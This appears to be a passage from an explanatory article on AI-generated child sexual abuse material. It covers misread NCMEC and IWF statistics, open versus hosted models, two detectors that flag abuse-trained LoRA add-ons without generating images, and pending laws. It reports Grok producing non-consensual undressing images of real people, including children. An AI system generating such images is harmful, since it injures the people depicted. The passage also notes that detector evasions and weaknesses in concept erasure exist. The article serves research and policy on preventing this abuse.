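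People who customise models seem to move to newer ones. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 add-ons on a large hosting platform. About 69% were for FLUX models, 18.5% for Stable Diffusion XL, and 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model used in most erasure experiments. That 4% is still about 2,500 add-ons for a model from 2022. The survey covered add-ons of every kind, so it can't show which models people choose when they want illegal images.

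A safer release also helps people who aren't looking for unsafe images. Africa and colleagues cite research suggesting that even unmodified base models can produce child sexual abuse material unintentionally. Ordinary users are affected by how their installed model behaves, regardless of whether a worse one exists elsewhere.

### What the abuse statistics count

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. British law sorts abuse images by severity, and 65% of these videos fell into the most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

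The number of videos rose about 265-fold, but from a very small base. The total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. According to the same page, open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. They may well have contributed to the increase, but the timing alone doesn't show how much. AI-generated material remains a relatively small part of all the abuse material the IWF handles.

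The American figures are much larger and easier to misread. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows that most of the 2025 reports were not about AI-generated abuse images. Many accounts treat them all as if they were, including Tangermann's *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (2026) and MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

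| Subject of the 2025 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images in training data, reported by Amazon | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images in training data, other reports | more than 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
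| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | more than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | more than 133,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scanning data before training, much as Thiel had scanned LAION-5B. Amazon told reporters it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced "a high percentage of false positives" (The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026)). In January 2026, Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, traced the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box that companies ticked for many different reasons (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). Amazon says none of the files it reported were AI-generated.

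Pfefferkorn concluded that there were actually few reports of AI-generated abuse material. That was reasonable for the first half of 2025, when companies other than Amazon filed about 105,000 AI-related reports, but the full-year figures support it less well. Sources other than Amazon filed about 400,000 reports over the whole year, so they must have filed nearly three times as many in the second half as in the first. NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, making or trying to make AI CSAM, but most are in the category of existing files without a text prompt, and it's unclear from that category how often the AI produced a new abusive image.

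The number of files gives a better idea of how much AI-generated material NCMEC has seen. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, of which the submitting companies had marked only about 11,000. The true number is probably higher, since companies submitted 61.8 million files in 2025 and staff labelled only 14.6 million. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims.

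None of these figures separates open models from hosted ones. NCMEC sorts its reports by what the user did, and the IWF's headline totals count the images and videos its analysts found. A file sometimes records which model and software produced it, but that record is easy to lose or delete.

NCMEC's totals also depend heavily on hosted services, because companies filed more than 99% of its reports in 2025. A company that monitors its users closely can add thousands of reports, while a person who makes images on a private computer adds none unless the files turn up elsewhere. These statistics therefore can't show whether open models cause more abuse than hosted ones, or whether safety tuning has reduced it.

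### Private copies and hosted services

Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Tangermann, that there is "almost no way to have oversight" of a model running on someone's own computer. She also said that offenders were using more than 500 open-source models, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. This is one of the few figures specifically about open models, but it is a count of models rather than images or victims. Its meaning could also depend heavily on whether it includes add-ons, since one base model can have thousands of them.

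Using a hosted service leaves evidence that using a private copy doesn't. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce child sexual abuse material. It also reports that some of the arrests came after X, Musk's social network, sent reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The same case shows that keeping the weights private gives a company the means to prevent and trace abuse, but doesn't ensure that the company uses them. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced images that undressed real people, including children, without their consent. In 2025, more than half of xAI's reports to NCMEC lacked the information needed to work out where an offence had happened, although NCMEC says the company's reporting improved in early 2026.

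Supporters of open models, such as Black Forest Labs, point to the research and small businesses that published weights make possible. Safety research has benefited too, since most of the erasure experiments used public versions of Stable Diffusion. Outsiders could hardly have found the weaknesses of ESD or UCE without inspecting and retraining the models. A developer could get part of this benefit by giving vetted researchers private access, but that would exclude many of the people who now test defences.

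For child sexual abuse material in particular, there is a strong argument for hosting a model instead of publishing its weights. A safety-tuned model can still produce some unsafe images, but a hosted service can catch some attempts to make them and report the user. With a private copy, nobody else sees the attempts, and the user can keep trying. It is less clear how much abuse a company would prevent by keeping its weights private, because people could still use the models already in circulation.

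### Checking add-ons without making images

Platforms that host models and add-ons are among the few places where anyone can still intervene after release. Civitai, which signed Thorn's principles, uses a form of concept erasure in its online image generator. This protects the model Civitai runs but does nothing about harmful add-ons that people upload for others to download.

Descriptions are a poor way to find such add-ons. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, only 21% of the files came with a detailed record of their training. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and a word that activates the add-on. Uploaders can also leave things out of the description or lie. A moderator could normally test a file by generating images with it, but in the United States and many other places it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material, even for a test.

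Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, found a way to check an add-on without producing a picture. The team, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, published its paper in April, and MIT announced the work in July. They call the method Gaussian probing:

1. Attach the add-on to its base model.
2. Feed in random noise, without a prompt.
3. Record the signals in selected inner layers over a series of denoising steps.
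4. Average the signals over the steps and over many samples of noise.
5. Give the result to a simple classifier trained on add-ons whose purpose is already known.

If h(ν, t) is the recorded signal for noise sample ν at step t, with m samples and T steps, the add-on's fingerprint is

(1/mT) Σ_ν Σ_t h(ν, t)

The software never turns the latent into a picture. The fingerprint reflects how the add-on changes the model's behaviour, whereas a classifier that uses only the weights may learn irrelevant details of the add-on's training.

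The researchers showed the difference with about 1,000 add-ons from a public platform, some for harmless content and some for adult pornography. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random pornographic add-on above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pornographic add-ons tended to change the weights more, so a classifier trained on raw weights could partly rely on the size of the change. When the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, that classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's score rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

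The main test used add-ons specialised for CSAM: 18 for one base model, 34 for a second and 74 for a third. The team accessed them through authorised organisations, without possessing the files or handling any abuse images. The classifier had to distinguish them from about 1,000 add-ons for harmless or lawful adult content.

It caught all 126. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless add-ons for the first two base models and 4.2% for the third. It also flagged about 2% to 4% of the add-ons for adult content, but Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of those may have been trained on abuse material.

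MIT's announcement, also carried by WebWire, describes the method as 100% accurate at identifying the harmful models. The method found every harmful model in the tests, but the samples were small. Even if the test files are typical of those in circulation, the true miss rates could be as high as 15%, 8% and 4% for the three base models, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater if several add-ons came from the same maker or the same training pictures. The researchers say their results show that the groups can be separated under the conditions they tested, not that detection would be nearly perfect in use.

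False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 add-ons in a month and one in 1,000 is made for abuse. If the method caught every harmful file and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 100 harmful files and 999 harmless ones, so only 9% of the flags would be right. With a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, just over 2% of the flags would be right. Moderators can't settle doubtful cases by generating images, so they would have to rely on descriptions, sample pictures and the uploader's history, or refuse to host anything the classifier flags.

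Refusing flagged files might be acceptable when the harm is this serious, but it would affect many lawful users. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automatic screening without clear policies and human oversight could gradually lead to censorship.

### Reading an add-on's weights

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, try to read an add-on's purpose from the file without running the model at all. A LoRA adds a matrix ΔW to one of the model's layers. In the simplest case it has the form

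ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so that ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

Here x is the incoming signal, a determines which signals the add-on responds to, w is the direction it adds to the output, and γ sets the strength. Take a = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 2. For an input of (1, 0), the add-on contributes (1.2, 1.6). Doubling γ gives (2.4, 3.2), which is longer but points the same way. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers that direction from the matrix, and in this simple case changing γ or a doesn't affect the result. Africa and colleagues collect one direction from each of the chosen cross-attention layers and train a classifier on these directions.

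The researchers trained 957 harmless add-ons for the test, including 300 based on AI-generated faces of adults, youths and children, with age as a lawful stand-in. The classifier distinguished the three age groups with a score of 0.993. When they applied it to 627 add-ons on unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it never confidently assigned any of them to an age group.

The method also worked fairly well when the add-on showed its subject only in response to a special word. The average score fell to 0.83, but it was 0.96 for add-ons trained on images of children. The team found two other ways of evading detection that worked moderately well, and withheld the details.

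The two methods seem to pick up partly different information. On the full set of seven subjects, Gaussian probing scored 0.986 and the weight-based method 0.976, while combining them gave at least 0.993. The weight-based method needs no graphics processor, so a platform could run it on every upload and use Gaussian probing, which takes more computation, only on suspicious files.

Africa and colleagues tested only harmless add-ons, so their results don't show that the method would detect abuse. A classifier that detects children would also flag an add-on made for children's book illustrations. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested real examples, so their results are stronger on this point.

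Neither team has shown that its method works on every kind of harmful model. Suriyakumar and colleagues looked only for add-ons trained directly on abusive material, not for merged models, combinations of add-ons or base models that can already produce it. Screening also depends on the platform's cooperation and can't stop people from exchanging files privately.

### What the law covers

Most laws on abuse material were written for images, not for models or add-ons. To close this gap, Britain's Crime and Policing Bill would create an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made for child sexual abuse. In March 2026 the bill was in its later stages in the House of Lords, and the IWF expected it to become law within weeks.

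The offence matters for private copies because it would let prosecutors act against someone who has such a generator even if they find no images. It is aimed at tools made or adapted for abuse, so a developer who publishes a general-purpose model would not obviously fall under it. AI-generated abuse images are already illegal in Britain, whether or not they look like photographs.

The British government has also moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF test AI models for this ability. Such tests could show whether a defence works on the real material, something most researchers can't lawfully check.

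In March 2026, the European Union was still negotiating a revision of its directive on child sexual abuse. The proposal would explicitly cover AI-generated material and criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing, distributing or offering AI models designed to produce it. The final wording and penalties were not yet settled.

In the United States, no federal law explicitly banned such generators as of March 2026. Prosecutors can use federal laws on abuse material when an image depicts a real child, and obscenity law when it is entirely AI-generated. According to the IWF, one district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI CSAM, but not its production. The ruling makes private copies harder to police, because prosecutors may have to prove that a person made the images and didn't just possess them.

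American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but using NCMEC's list of image fingerprints is voluntary. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to the list, out of more than 2,000 registered to send reports. The STOP CSAM Act, reintroduced in Congress in May 2025, would increase the liability of services that host, store or promote such material. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a platform that hosts a model add-on, since the file contains no pictures.

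Victims have also filed a proposed class action against Stability AI and xAI (renamed SpaceXAI by July 2026), alleging that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of children. New plaintiffs joined in July 2026 and say the images show them as children, according to Huo (2026), *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. xAI has itself sued a user over Grok's output, according to Techdirt.

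One defendant, xAI, runs Grok as a service and can see what users ask for, while the other, Stability AI, is best known for publishing its models' weights. The case could therefore test whether a developer is responsible for what other people do with copies it no longer controls. If courts hold developers responsible, the quality of the safety tuning before release could become evidence of whether they took reasonable care.
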